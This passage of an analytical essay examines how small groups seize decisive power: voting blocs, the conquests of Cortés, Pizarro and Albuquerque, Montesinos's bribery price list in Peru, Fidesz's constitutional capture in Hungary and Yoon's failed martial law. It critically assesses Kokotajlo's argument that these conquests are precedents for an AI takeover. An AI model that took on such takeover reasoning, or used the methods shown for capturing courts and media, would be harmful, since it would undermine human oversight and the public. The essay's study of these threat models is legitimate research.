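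To find out why the prediction failed, they took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states, which destroyed any regional pattern. The best-fitting power became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin-tossing predicts. So the model fails because voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts millions of people in the same direction, and adding voters does not average that shift away.

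Shared swings in opinion greatly increase the number of members a bloc needs. Suppose the yes share among a million voters varies from one vote to the next with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. This illustrative figure is somewhat smaller than the errors of about 3.5 points that Gelman and colleagues report for a model forecasting state results. A swing of 2.5 points moves 25,000 people from one side to the other and changes the gap by 50,000 votes. A bloc therefore needs about 50,000 members, 5% of the electorate, to get its way 84% of the time. With 1,000 members it succeeds in about 51% of votes, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. With the same swing among 100 million voters, the bloc would still need 5% of the electorate, or about five million members.

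Small groups can still be decisive when votes are held in large blocks. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a council whose four members hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three make a majority, so the member with 6 votes has as much power as the member with 12, and the member with 2 has none. Someone wanting to buy influence would do well to approach the member with 6. But that member's votes matter only when the members with 12 and 9 disagree, so a pact between those two would leave the buyer with no influence.

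Winning one vote also falls well short of decisive influence, since the losers can usually try again. A bloc with an 84% chance of winning each vote would win ten separate votes in a row only about 18% of the time. If the other voters choose independently, as if by coin toss, growing the bloc from 1,000 to 3,000 members raises that chance to about 99%. If voters swing together, reaching 99% takes about 150,000 members, or 15% of the original electorate, which is the size of a large political party. A group that could cause the swings would need far fewer members, but it would take experiments on persuasion to find out whether anyone can move voters on that scale.

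## Histories of conquest by small forces

Much evidence survives about who resisted the European conquests of the sixteenth century and when, but the winners wrote most of it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three of these conquests to argue against the view that a conqueror must outweigh everyone else combined. He concluded that a small force can occasionally take a large region with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. He warned that he was not a historian, and he explained in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he had read only Wikipedia articles when he wrote the essay, so his figures need checking.

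### Mexico

According to Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel* compiles the early chroniclers' figures, which are somewhat higher. Bernal Díaz, a soldier on the expedition, counted 508 men, about 100 sailors and 16 horses. Francisco López de Gómara, who wrote an early history of the conquest, counted 550 Spaniards, 50 sailors and 200 porters from Cuba. Including sailors and porters, the party was nearer 800 people than 500, still tiny compared with the empire's population.

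Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, authorised about 600 men and eleven ships for Cortés's expedition, according to Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*. Cortés staked everything he owned and went into debt to build and stock the ships, but after five centuries it is hard to say how much he and Velázquez each paid.

On the way inland, Cortés fought the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had held out against the Aztecs for decades, and then allied with them. In Tenochtitlán, an island capital of more than 200,000 people, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. Velázquez then sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who surprised them with fewer than 300 Spaniards and some 200 local warriors and added the survivors to his army. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city revolted.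 When the Spaniards fled the city on the night of 30 June 1520, they lost between 800 and 1,200 men, more than Cortés had landed with.

Cortés began the final siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards. His original 600 and Narváez's 900, less the losses in the night retreat from the city in 1520, leave 300 to 700, so several hundred more must have joined him. The conquest thus used around 2,000 Spaniards, four times the number in Kokotajlo's account of the landing. Almost half of them had come with Narváez, on an expedition that Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, paid for in order to stop Cortés.

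By the decisive battle for Tenochtitlán, Cortés's native army was a hundred times larger than his Spanish force. Kokotajlo puts 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors on Cortés's side at the siege and 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an essay by the historian Matthew Restall, puts the Spaniards at under 1 per cent of the attackers. Most of the rest were subjects of the Aztecs. In a book discussed in Kirkus Reviews, Restall estimates that 200 native soldiers fought for every Spaniard, and that together they outnumbered the defenders four or five to one. With 1,000 Spaniards, that means about 200,000 attackers against 40,000 or 50,000 defenders, well below Kokotajlo's lowest figure for the Aztec side.

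Carballo (2021) argues in *Native conquistadors* that the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire would have been impossible without Indigenous allies. The Tlaxcaltecs alone supplied food, knowledge of the country, tens of thousands of experienced warriors, and a refuge after the Spaniards fled the capital. Cortés could not count on keeping his allies. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on the main temple. According to Restall's account for Oxford University Press, tens of thousands of allies went home and returned in July, when the defenders were retreating into one corner of the city. People who want to be on the winning side behave this way, and an army made up of them can break up within a week.

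The city surrendered on 13 August. In Restall's view, the 1,000 Spaniards there were far from controlling Mexico, and two native city-states, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, looked ready to dominate the region. Spanish captains campaigned in and around the former empire for another 26 years, still with more native troops than Spanish ones.

### Peru

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, according to Kokotajlo. An epidemic had recently swept the empire, which was much larger than the Aztec one, and a civil war was just ending. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to a meeting. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his unarmed retinue and took him hostage, then ruled the empire through him for months. Of the cases in this group, this one comes closest to the idea of a pivotal position, because Pizarro gained control without defeating the Inca armies, which stood back, perhaps for fear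 of endangering the emperor.

Holding Peru took far more people. Pizarro killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals, occupied the capital, Cuzco, and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped, destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco in 1536. Restall judges that Manco would probably have eliminated Pizarro's forces if other Andeans, including two of his brothers, had not joined the Spanish side, eventually with more than 4,000 men. The Spaniards did not fully control Peru until 1572. The figure of 168 leaves out all the reinforcements, including the four columns Manco destroyed.

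The archaeologist R. Alan Covey points out that few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule, and that Spaniards who had taken no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts (book reviewed in Dyck 2024, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*). Estimates of how many Incas fought, and for whom, are therefore less reliable than the headcount of Pizarro's company.

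### The Indian Ocean and Bengal

In 1506, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the seizure of the main ports around the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had largely carried it out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons, though Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. Local allies were crucial too. But the King of Portugal backed the campaign and sent ships and reinforcements, so its resources included part of a state's navy.

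How much Albuquerque won is disputed. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* objected that the Portuguese took some contested land at the edge of India, became one very minor power among many there, and achieved nothing of note in China or Japan. Replying to a similar objection, Kokotajlo wrote that Malacca, one of the captured ports, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. Both points can be true, because Albuquerque took cities without gaining decisive influence over the large states behind them. He did gain a hold on shipping. Merchants crossed the ocean with the monsoon winds, which reverse twice a year, so the commander of a small fleet could know roughly when and where they would pass.

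At Plassey in Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading company, won with even less fighting. He had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000 under the nawab, Bengal's ruler. Clive had already arranged for the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides, and a large part of the army stayed out of the battle with him. The Company made Mir Jafar the new nawab and gained about £2.5 million from the victory, while Clive himself gained £234,000. The money came from the defeated nawab's treasury and was many times what the conspiracy had cost.

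The East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 let it install Mir Jafar as ruler of Bengal, but did not yet give it control of the province. Within a few years the Company replaced him, quarrelled with his successor and had to win a much harder battle, at Buxar in 1764, before it acquired the right to collect the province's taxes. From then on it also had to pay for the armies that held the province.

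### Cunning, disease or allies

Kokotajlo credits the victories to technology together with skill in strategy and diplomacy. He argues that technology alone was not enough, and doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left, even though they knew the country better. The Spaniards also had experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. After further reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He also suspected that Cortés could not have won without the small fleet his shipbuilder built on the lake around Tenochtitlán.

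Matthew Barnett replied soon after the essay appeared that he thought it had missed the main cause. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity, and he cited an estimate that 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas had died. He argued that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses more than 90 per cent of its power, because its chain of command breaks and the survivors are sick or starving, and that outsiders who would otherwise have had no chance can then defeat it. If he is right, the conquests show the effects of epidemics and provide little evidence of what small advantages in skill can achieve.

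Kokotajlo had several answers:

- Albuquerque won without any help from disease.
- Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies.
- Even if disease cost the Aztecs and Incas nine tenths of their strength, they were still about a thousand times stronger than the invaders, instead of ten thousand.
- The loss by the time of Pizarro's invasion was nearer half, comparable to the Black Death in Europe, and he knew of no band of adventurers that took over a European kingdom then.

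The second answer is the strongest. It shows that the Spaniards did not need disease to reach the emperor or win over Tlaxcala, though they lost the capital before they won the war. The first works only if a string of ports is the same kind of prize as an empire. The third assumes that power falls in proportion to population, which Barnett denies. In terms of the contest function, he claims that the epidemic reduced the share of their population that the defenders could mobilise by much more than it reduced the population itself.

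Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. He sensibly wrote down predictions before reading the first, William Prescott's from the 1840s. Afterwards he judged that Cortés would have had a better than 10 per cent chance of success without the disease, and possibly better than even. Dyck says recent historians are trying to escape Prescott's tradition because it makes European men the main actors and gives Indigenous people secondary roles. When a commenter recommended newer work, including Restall's, Kokotajlo replied that it looked more tendentious than Prescott.

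The historians whom Dyck reviews consider it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards beat huge empires, because a wide range of people fought those wars for their own reasons. Stefan Rinke, for example, treats the fall of Tenochtitlán as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Restall has come to regard even the phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, since local leaders often made the alliances.

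These historians also distrust the Spanish sources. Veterans wrote to advertise their own deeds, and royal chroniclers wrote to glorify Spain, so both gained by making the odds against the Spanish look worse. Gómara claimed that the Aztecs sacrificed 50,000 people a year, but archaeologists have found nothing to support figures on that scale, according to The New York Review of Books. His count of Cortés's men is more believable because it is close to Díaz's, but there is no similar check on Spanish estimates of the enemy's numbers.

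Kokotajlo agrees that allies were essential. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes a takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better candidate for the throne than his rivals, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. In the discussion that followed, he said that from a list of Cortés's and Pizarro's equipment, he would have expected them to beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires 10,000 times larger. But the second ratio compares an expedition with a whole population. If Restall's estimate for the siege is right, the Spaniards' side was the larger one, and the puzzle is how so few foreigners came to lead it.

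The Spaniards may not have led the alliance against Tenochtitlán for most of the war. Tlaxcala's leaders had their own reasons to destroy the city and found the Spaniards useful. According to Carballo, they mistakenly expected Spain to rule as a victorious Mesoamerican city would, collecting taxes and otherwise leaving its subjects to govern themselves. Spain was instead beginning to rule directly, though Tlaxcala kept partial autonomy for the rest of the century. Disease continued to kill Indigenous people on every side while more Spaniards kept arriving. Epidemics may therefore have mattered more to how the Spaniards kept Mexico than to how they took its capital.

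Resisting earlier might not have helped the Aztecs much. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* argues that, even with centuries of hindsight, it is hard to say what they should have done. Killing Cortés might only have gained them time and provoked a worse attack, and they could not have known what the strangers' arrival meant.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover would require only a lead like the conquistadors', not godlike technology. He concedes that an AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it. That is a lot to make up for, because by his own account experience is what set the Spaniards apart. People who read about Cortés today also have knowledge that the Incas lacked.

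### The expeditions that failed

Three famous successes are weak evidence of how often such conquests succeed. Kokotajlo denied choosing them selectively, because all three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and he wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failures. When asked in his later talk about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and several such parties are easy to name.

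| Expedition | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Francisco de Montejo to Yucatán, 1527–28 | More than 250 men | Won two battles against the Maya and left without conquering them |
| Pánfilo de Narváez to Florida, 1527–36 | About 600 | Four members reached Mexico City alive |
| Pedro de Alvarado to the northern Inca empire, 1534–35 | Spaniards and over 1,000 Indigenous conscripts | Many froze in the Andes, and a rival had already founded a city there |
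| Diego de Almagro to Chile, 1535–37 | 500 Spaniards, 100 enslaved Africans, 10,000–15,000 Indigenous auxiliaries | Found no riches and turned back |

The Welsers, a German banking family, also governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556, but they lost the colony despite the large sums of money behind it.

Even counting failed expeditions, the number of men needed per conquest is small relative to the population conquered. If Mexico and Peru are the two successes among seven attempts, counting Venezuela, there were three and a half expeditions for each success. At 600 men per expedition, that is about 2,100 men, less than 0.1 per cent of an empire of several million. With ten times as many failures, the number of men per success would still be below 1 per cent.

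These failures matter more for showing which societies a small force could take. Neither Florida nor Chile had an emperor to kidnap or a hated capital that its subjects would help to sack. Narváez may also have been a poor commander, since he led both the army that Cortés captured and the one that perished around the Gulf of Mexico. In Yucatán the Maya had many small states, and Montejo's family made a series of unreliable alliances but never gained the whole peninsula. The commenter who doubted the Portuguese achievements thought that this fragmentation had made the Maya more resilient. A centralised empire can be easier to seize than a collection of villages because the conqueror can rule through its existing administration.

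Kokotajlo answers that the Americas held no other empires for the Spaniards to fail against. This is fair, but it leaves only two attempts on empires there, and they were not independent, because Pizarro had learned from Cortés. Two such cases are far too few to estimate how often a small force would succeed.

### Output and deaths during the expansion

Kokotajlo argues that Europeans secured their dominance long before growth in world output picked up, but this depends on his date of 1700, which is open to challenge. The same sceptical commenter noted that in 1800 China and India were still major powers, Europeans in Africa mostly depended on the goodwill of local rulers, and no single power controlled most of America. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to follow.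 For Mexico, that could be the 1520s or the 1540s. It is much harder to believe that India had lost its last chance by 1700, when the Company had yet to win either of its battles for Bengal.

His evidence for output was a curve by David Roodman, a researcher who has modelled ten thousand years of economic history. Nobody measured world output in 1600, so researchers reconstruct it, largely from estimates of population and living standards at widely spaced dates. The curve could therefore miss a collapse lasting several decades in one region.

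The population of the Americas collapsed after 1492. Estimates of its size in that year range from under 10 million to over 100 million, and estimates of the number who died vary just as widely. If there were 50 million people and four fifths of them died over the next century and a half, 40 million died, or about 8 per cent of a world population of perhaps 500 million. If there were 10 million, the same proportion gives 8 million deaths, or under 2 per cent. Even the larger loss, with output per person unchanged, would lower world output by only about a twentieth of one per cent a year. Growth elsewhere could hide a fall that small, though the deaths would be obvious in any count made in Mexico or Peru.

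The campaign against Tenochtitlán also killed an estimated 100,000 to 240,000 people, in a region whose capital had little more than 200,000 inhabitants. Those deaths amounted to at most one in 2,000 people worldwide.

Whether these deaths are evidence against the possibility of a quiet takeover depends on whether disease decided the conquests, which is disputed. If Barnett is right, mass death was the means of conquest, and anyone counting the dead would have seen the takeover happening. If the conquerors would have won anyway, the epidemics were a separate disaster that any ships from Europe could have brought, and the deaths are weak evidence of what seizing power requires. Plassey is a clearer case because no epidemic decided it. The battle killed or wounded several hundred men in a province of many millions, and a count of Bengal's dead in 1757 would hardly have shown that its government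 had changed hands.

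## Records of states taken through their own offices

A president or prime minister who wants more power than the law allows already has soldiers, officials and a budget at his disposal, whereas Clive needed a commander inside the nawab's army to change sides. Peru in the 1990s, Hungary after 2010 and South Korea in December 2024 are well-documented attempts, and the South Korean one failed.

Researchers can use such records to learn how an office-holder took control and, in Peru, what he paid, but not to estimate how often the method works. Investigators have Montesinos's receipts only because his government fell. A plotter who abandoned his plan, or who hid his files better, would have left nothing to study.

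### Peru's price list

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990 and made Montesinos his adviser and the unofficial head of the national intelligence service, the SIN. In 1992 he carried out a self-coup, closing Congress and suspending the constitution. Elections returned in 1995, but that year Fujimori began moving judges into provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. By 1997, 73 per cent of the judiciary held such posts.

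The receipts and videotapes that McMillan and Zoido studied date from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term. They therefore show what it cost to keep control of institutions that Fujimori had already weakened. Nobody has a comparable record of what the 1992 seizure of power cost.

A majority in Congress cost little to buy. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Most got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, when a member's official pay and expenses were about $9,000. Most senior judges got $5,000 to $10,000 a month, and three of the five judges on a Supreme Court panel were enough to decide a case.

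Television cost far more. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, and Channel 2 received $500,000. The study's figures for Channel 5 are inconsistent. The price given in its text is about the same as Channel 2's, but the study also lists a $9 million contract.

| Who was paid | Cost per month | Yearly rate as a share of Peru's output in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | under $300,000 | 0.007% |
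| Judges | about $250,000 | 0.006% |
| Television channels | over $3 million | 0.07% |
| All three | about $3.55 million | 0.08% |

The shares are based on the World Bank's figure for Peru's GDP in 2000, $51.7 billion, as given in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Peru*. The judges' total is a guess because it combines known payments of about $100,000 a month with amounts McMillan and Zoido assumed for 26 other judges.

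The yearly rate is also hypothetical, because Montesinos may never have paid all three groups at the full rate in the same month. The main television contracts ran from November 1999 to April 2000, and the members of Congress signed theirs in April and May. The true cost could be higher too, since his bookkeeper said that $8 million to $9 million a month was flowing into the SIN by 2000, which would be about 0.2 per cent of output over a year. Prosecutors later estimated that the regime had embezzled over $600 million, or roughly an eighth of one per cent of Peru's output from 1991 to 2000.

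Hardly any of this money was Montesinos's own, and taxpayers paid for much of the corruption of Peru's legislature. The SIN's secret budget gave him about $1.1 million a month that he did not have to account for, and the interior ministry and the armed forces gave him another $750,000 in cash. The rest came from state contracts and from partners in arms deals and other illegal businesses.

### How the bargains were kept

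No court would have enforced these deals, so Montesinos had to enforce them himself. He paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a promise lost the later payments. Channel 2's owners also had to give him a letter of credit each month for the full $500,000, which he destroyed only after they had done what they promised. In return for the money, they let him review every news programme before it aired and broadcast nothing about any candidate without his written approval.

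Montesinos checked that he was getting what he had paid for. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock and timed the coverage of each side, and he met television executives at 12:30 each day to plan the evening news. According to Felch and Montgomery's *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, he wrote some of the stories himself.

The videotapes also protected Montesinos. They proved that the person taking the cash was as guilty as the person handing it over, so neither could safely denounce the other. Because the tapes incriminated Fujimori too, he could not dismiss Montesinos. But Montesinos kept more than 1,600 tapes, and the theft of just one could expose the whole network.

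Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, refused to cooperate and lost control of the channel. In 1997 it reported on torture inside the SIN and on Montesinos's income. The interior ministry revoked Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, and because foreigners could not legally own a television channel, a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier.

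Punishing him also caused trouble for the government. Protesters demonstrated noisily in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned the interference, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court held a hearing on the case.

### Why television cost most

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido think this is only part of the answer, because the channels were heavily in debt and their owners needed money.

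They put more weight on bargaining power. Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members and bought a few extra, so he could turn down anyone who asked too much and go to another. But he needed every channel with a large audience, because a single independent one could expose him. Each owner could therefore demand a large part of what control was worth to Montesinos, however many other owners he had already bought.

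Their other explanation is that television helps the public act together. Citizens can remove a government that breaks the rules only if many act at once, which makes protest a coordination game. People who see a crime reported on the evening news know that millions of others have seen it too, whereas readers of a small newspaper don't know whether anyone else has read about it. About 95 per cent of Lima households had a television. *El Comercio*, one of the two best-selling newspapers, had about 600,000 readers, and Montesinos didn't think it worth worrying about.

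McMillan and Zoido conclude from the prices that the news media were the strongest check on the government. They also suggest that control of the courts would have been worth nothing to Montesinos without control of television. The Ivcher case makes this doubtful. A judge bribed with a few thousand dollars delivered a channel whose owner had refused millions, so Montesinos got television partly through the courts. The low price of a judge shows that many judges were for sale, but it is little evidence of how much damage a corrupt one could do.

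### What the prices leave out

Besides cash, Montesinos used state advertising, tax relief and loan refinancing, none of which is included in the monthly totals. The state became Peru's largest advertiser, and its advertising spending rose by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999. Media companies could work off tax debts by running free government advertisements. Montesinos also persuaded a bank to refinance the $13 million or $14 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed, and settled a tax problem for the banker in return.

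Threats are missing as well. SIN agents filmed people in a brothel with hidden cameras, and Montesinos used the recordings for blackmail. Independent journalists faced libel suits, arbitrary arrest and death threats. Montesinos told a subordinate that killing Ivcher would be madness, but he also ran death squads, and the people who took his money presumably knew that.

The study's largest omission is the army. Fujimori could not have closed Congress in 1992 if the soldiers had refused, and Montesinos kept his hold over the generals until 2000. McMillan and Zoido quote a Peruvian analyst who thought Montesinos gained his influence by linking an army that had lost its prestige with a president who had no party. The recorded money went from the military to the SIN, which received $40.4 million from the defence ministry between 1992 and 2000. The study puts no price on whatever the generals received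 for their loyalty. The figure of 0.08 per cent is therefore the cost of corrupting the civilian checks on a government that already had the army's support.

### Growth, and the end of the regime

None of this showed in Peru's national output. Growth averaged 4.0 per cent a year from 1991 to 2000, up from −1.2 per cent in the previous ten years, according to McMillan and Zoido. The yearly rates in *Memoria 2000*, the annual report of Peru's central bank (BCRP), agree with the 4.0 per cent average. Output fell by 0.4 per cent in 1992, the year of the self-coup, then rose by 4.8 per cent in 1993 and 12.8 per cent in 1994.

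Growth was much weaker in the years of the recorded bribes, averaging 1.2 per cent from 1998 to 2000. McMillan and Zoido cite this as evidence against the claim that the regime was good for the economy. But the weak growth is poor evidence that bribery slowed the economy, because Peru suffered economic shocks at the same time. Fishmeal and fish-oil production halved in 1998 after El Niño warmed the coastal waters, and the Russian default that August made lenders wary of poorer countries.

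The political crisis did leave a trace in figures on foreign capital. In the English edition of its *Annual Report 2000*, the Central Reserve Bank of Peru blames political uncertainty for a fall in direct investment and long-term private loans from $2,479 million in 1999 to $1,244 million in 2000. Output still grew by 3.1 per cent that year. Investors seem to have reacted once the regime was visibly in trouble, not while Montesinos was quietly buying its institutions. Felch and Montgomery note that much of the world then saw Peru as a budding free-market democracy.

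Fujimori won his third term in May 2000, in an election widely believed to have been rigged. On 14 September an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a stolen tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down, and reminded Fujimori that they had the press under control.

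They did not control Channel N, a cable channel with a few tens of thousands of viewers that belonged to *El Comercio*. The channel showed the tape repeatedly until the bribed channels began showing it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had heard about the tape for the other owners to ignore it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and more than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges.

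Montesinos may have thought Channel N was too small to matter, or its owners may have cared too much about their reputation to sell. Either way, his spending on the large channels gave him very little protection while a small one was free to broadcast.

### Hungary: from a majority of votes to a new constitution

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, needed no secret payments to rewrite Hungary's constitution. It used public votes in parliament, and the sequence is easy to follow:

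1. In April 2010 Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats (KDNP), won 52.7 per cent of the party-list vote. They also won 173 of the 176 single-member districts, which gave them 263 of the 386 seats, five more than two thirds.
2. Two thirds of the deputies could amend the constitution. A clause added in 1995 required four fifths to agree on the procedure for writing a new one, but two thirds could delete that clause, and in July 2010 they did.
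3. The same summer they changed how parliament nominated judges to the Constitutional Court. Each party had previously had one seat on the nominating committee, and now the seats followed each party's strength in parliament, so Fidesz could choose judges alone. When the court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament took away most of its power to review budget and tax laws.
4. Media laws passed in 2010 created a five-member Media Council to regulate broadcasters. Parliament filled all five places with Fidesz nominees for nine years. The council's president also appointed the head of the fund that ran public television and radio.
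5. In April 2011, 262 deputies voted for a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. Parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and during 2013 judges chosen by Fidesz became a majority.
6. A new electoral law cut parliament to 199 seats, redrew the districts and gave extra weight to the winner's surplus votes. In 2014 Fidesz and its ally won 44.9 per cent of the list vote and 133 seats, again two thirds.

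Very few people held the offices that mattered once the laws were in place. There were 15 constitutional judges and five members of the Media Council. The head of a new National Judicial Office had the main say in appointing ordinary judges, and the prosecutor general decided which corruption cases went to court. All 22 were chosen by a two-thirds vote of parliament for nine or twelve years. Thirteen loyal people were enough to control these offices, because the judges and the council needed only majorities of eight and three. A three-member Budget Council could also veto the national budget, and if parliament failed to pass one by the end of March, the president could call an election.

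Fidesz first had to win about 2.7 million votes and then keep 263 deputies voting together, which a tiny group could not have done without a mass party. The Hungarian record supports the narrower claim that a faction that wins one large election can turn a temporary majority into long-lasting control with almost no further resources. The party's gains in 2010 also depended on voters' anger at the outgoing Socialists, which Orbán could exploit without having spent resources to create it.

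Orbán lost and conceded the election of 12 April 2026, which was held under the same electoral system. The opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 53.18 per cent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, against 38.61 per cent and 52 seats for Fidesz and its ally, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). *Elections in Hungary* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, attributes the size of the victory in seats to a system that rewards the winner. Turnout was a record 79.5 per cent on preliminary figures, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026).

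So Fidesz never had decisive influence in the strict sense, and the result counts against treating gradual takeovers like the one Davidson saw in Hungary as permanent. But the reversal took 16 years, and the size of Tisza's majority mattered. Tisza won eight more seats than the 133 it needed for a two-thirds majority. With 120 seats it could have formed a government and passed ordinary laws, but it could not have changed the constitution or the many other laws for which Fidesz had required more than a simple majority. Judges, a prosecutor and a Budget Council that it had not chosen would have remained in place.

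A two-thirds majority allows Magyar to undo what Orbán did, or to repeat it. The winner's bonus creates a pivotal position that no party holds permanently. Fidesz, which designed the bonus, lost it in 2026 to an opponent with almost the same share of the vote as Fidesz had won in 2010.

### South Korea: a failure in six hours

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He commanded the armed forces and had a loyal defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, but the opposition controlled the National Assembly. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, but several testified that he told them of the decision instead of asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

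The constitution allows the Assembly to end martial law by a majority of all its 300 members, so the plan depended on keeping 151 of them from voting. A decree issued in the name of the army chief, Park An-su, banned all political activity and placed the media under military control. Other officers and officials had more specific tasks:

- The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, had his officers block the gates of the Assembly.
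- Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, sent troops into the building. He testified that Yoon told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out.
- Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, had a list of politicians to arrest. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the civilian intelligence service, testified that Yoon told him to help with the arrests and that he did not do so.
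- Other soldiers went to the offices of the election commission.

Yoon disputed these accounts. By prosecutors' count, he used about 1,600 soldiers, roughly 0.3 per cent of the country's armed forces, and about 3,000 police officers.

The plan failed at several points within a few hours. An officer controlling the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, and lawmakers climbed the fence to get into the Assembly. A colonel in the capital's garrison testified that he told a unit on its way there to wait at a bridge. Television stations and lawmakers' phones broadcast the events live, so people could see that others were resisting.

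At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. If soldiers had kept 40 of them away, the motion would have failed by one vote. Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after he declared it.

When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the National Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Fujimori had an obedient army and wide popularity when he closed Peru's Congress in 1992, and Yoon had neither. Yoon's control of the top of the chain of command was not enough, because people further down could delay, question orders or do nothing.

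The attempt was highly visible. The stock market plunged, as The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* notes, and the political crisis eased only after an early presidential election in June 2025. Yoon also used state employees to protect himself after his defeat. The Presidential Security Service used barricades to block investigators who came to arrest him in January 2025, and the investigators managed to arrest him only on a second attempt later that month.

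Yoon has faced several trials, and the most serious is not over. In a final ruling in July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' rights, falsifying the martial-law proclamation and obstructing his arrest. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). He was charged in that case with sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Kim also received 23 years, and Yeo ten.

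A district court gave Yoon a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He says declaring martial law was a warning to the opposition, not an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

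## Datasets of coups

The best-known kind of coup dataset leaves out Fujimori's closing of Congress and Yoon's martial law. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* counts only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and Fujimori and Yoon each held that office. Powell and Thyne found 52 self-coups in older lists and excluded them all. The true number is probably higher, because the 52 are only those that earlier researchers had classified as coups. The article gives no success rate for them.

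### About half succeed

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier collections into a list of 2,141 possible coups and looked for evidence of each. They dropped rebel offensives, popular protests, and 167 plots and rumours in which nobody had openly moved to take power. That left 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which is a much weaker condition than decisive influence.

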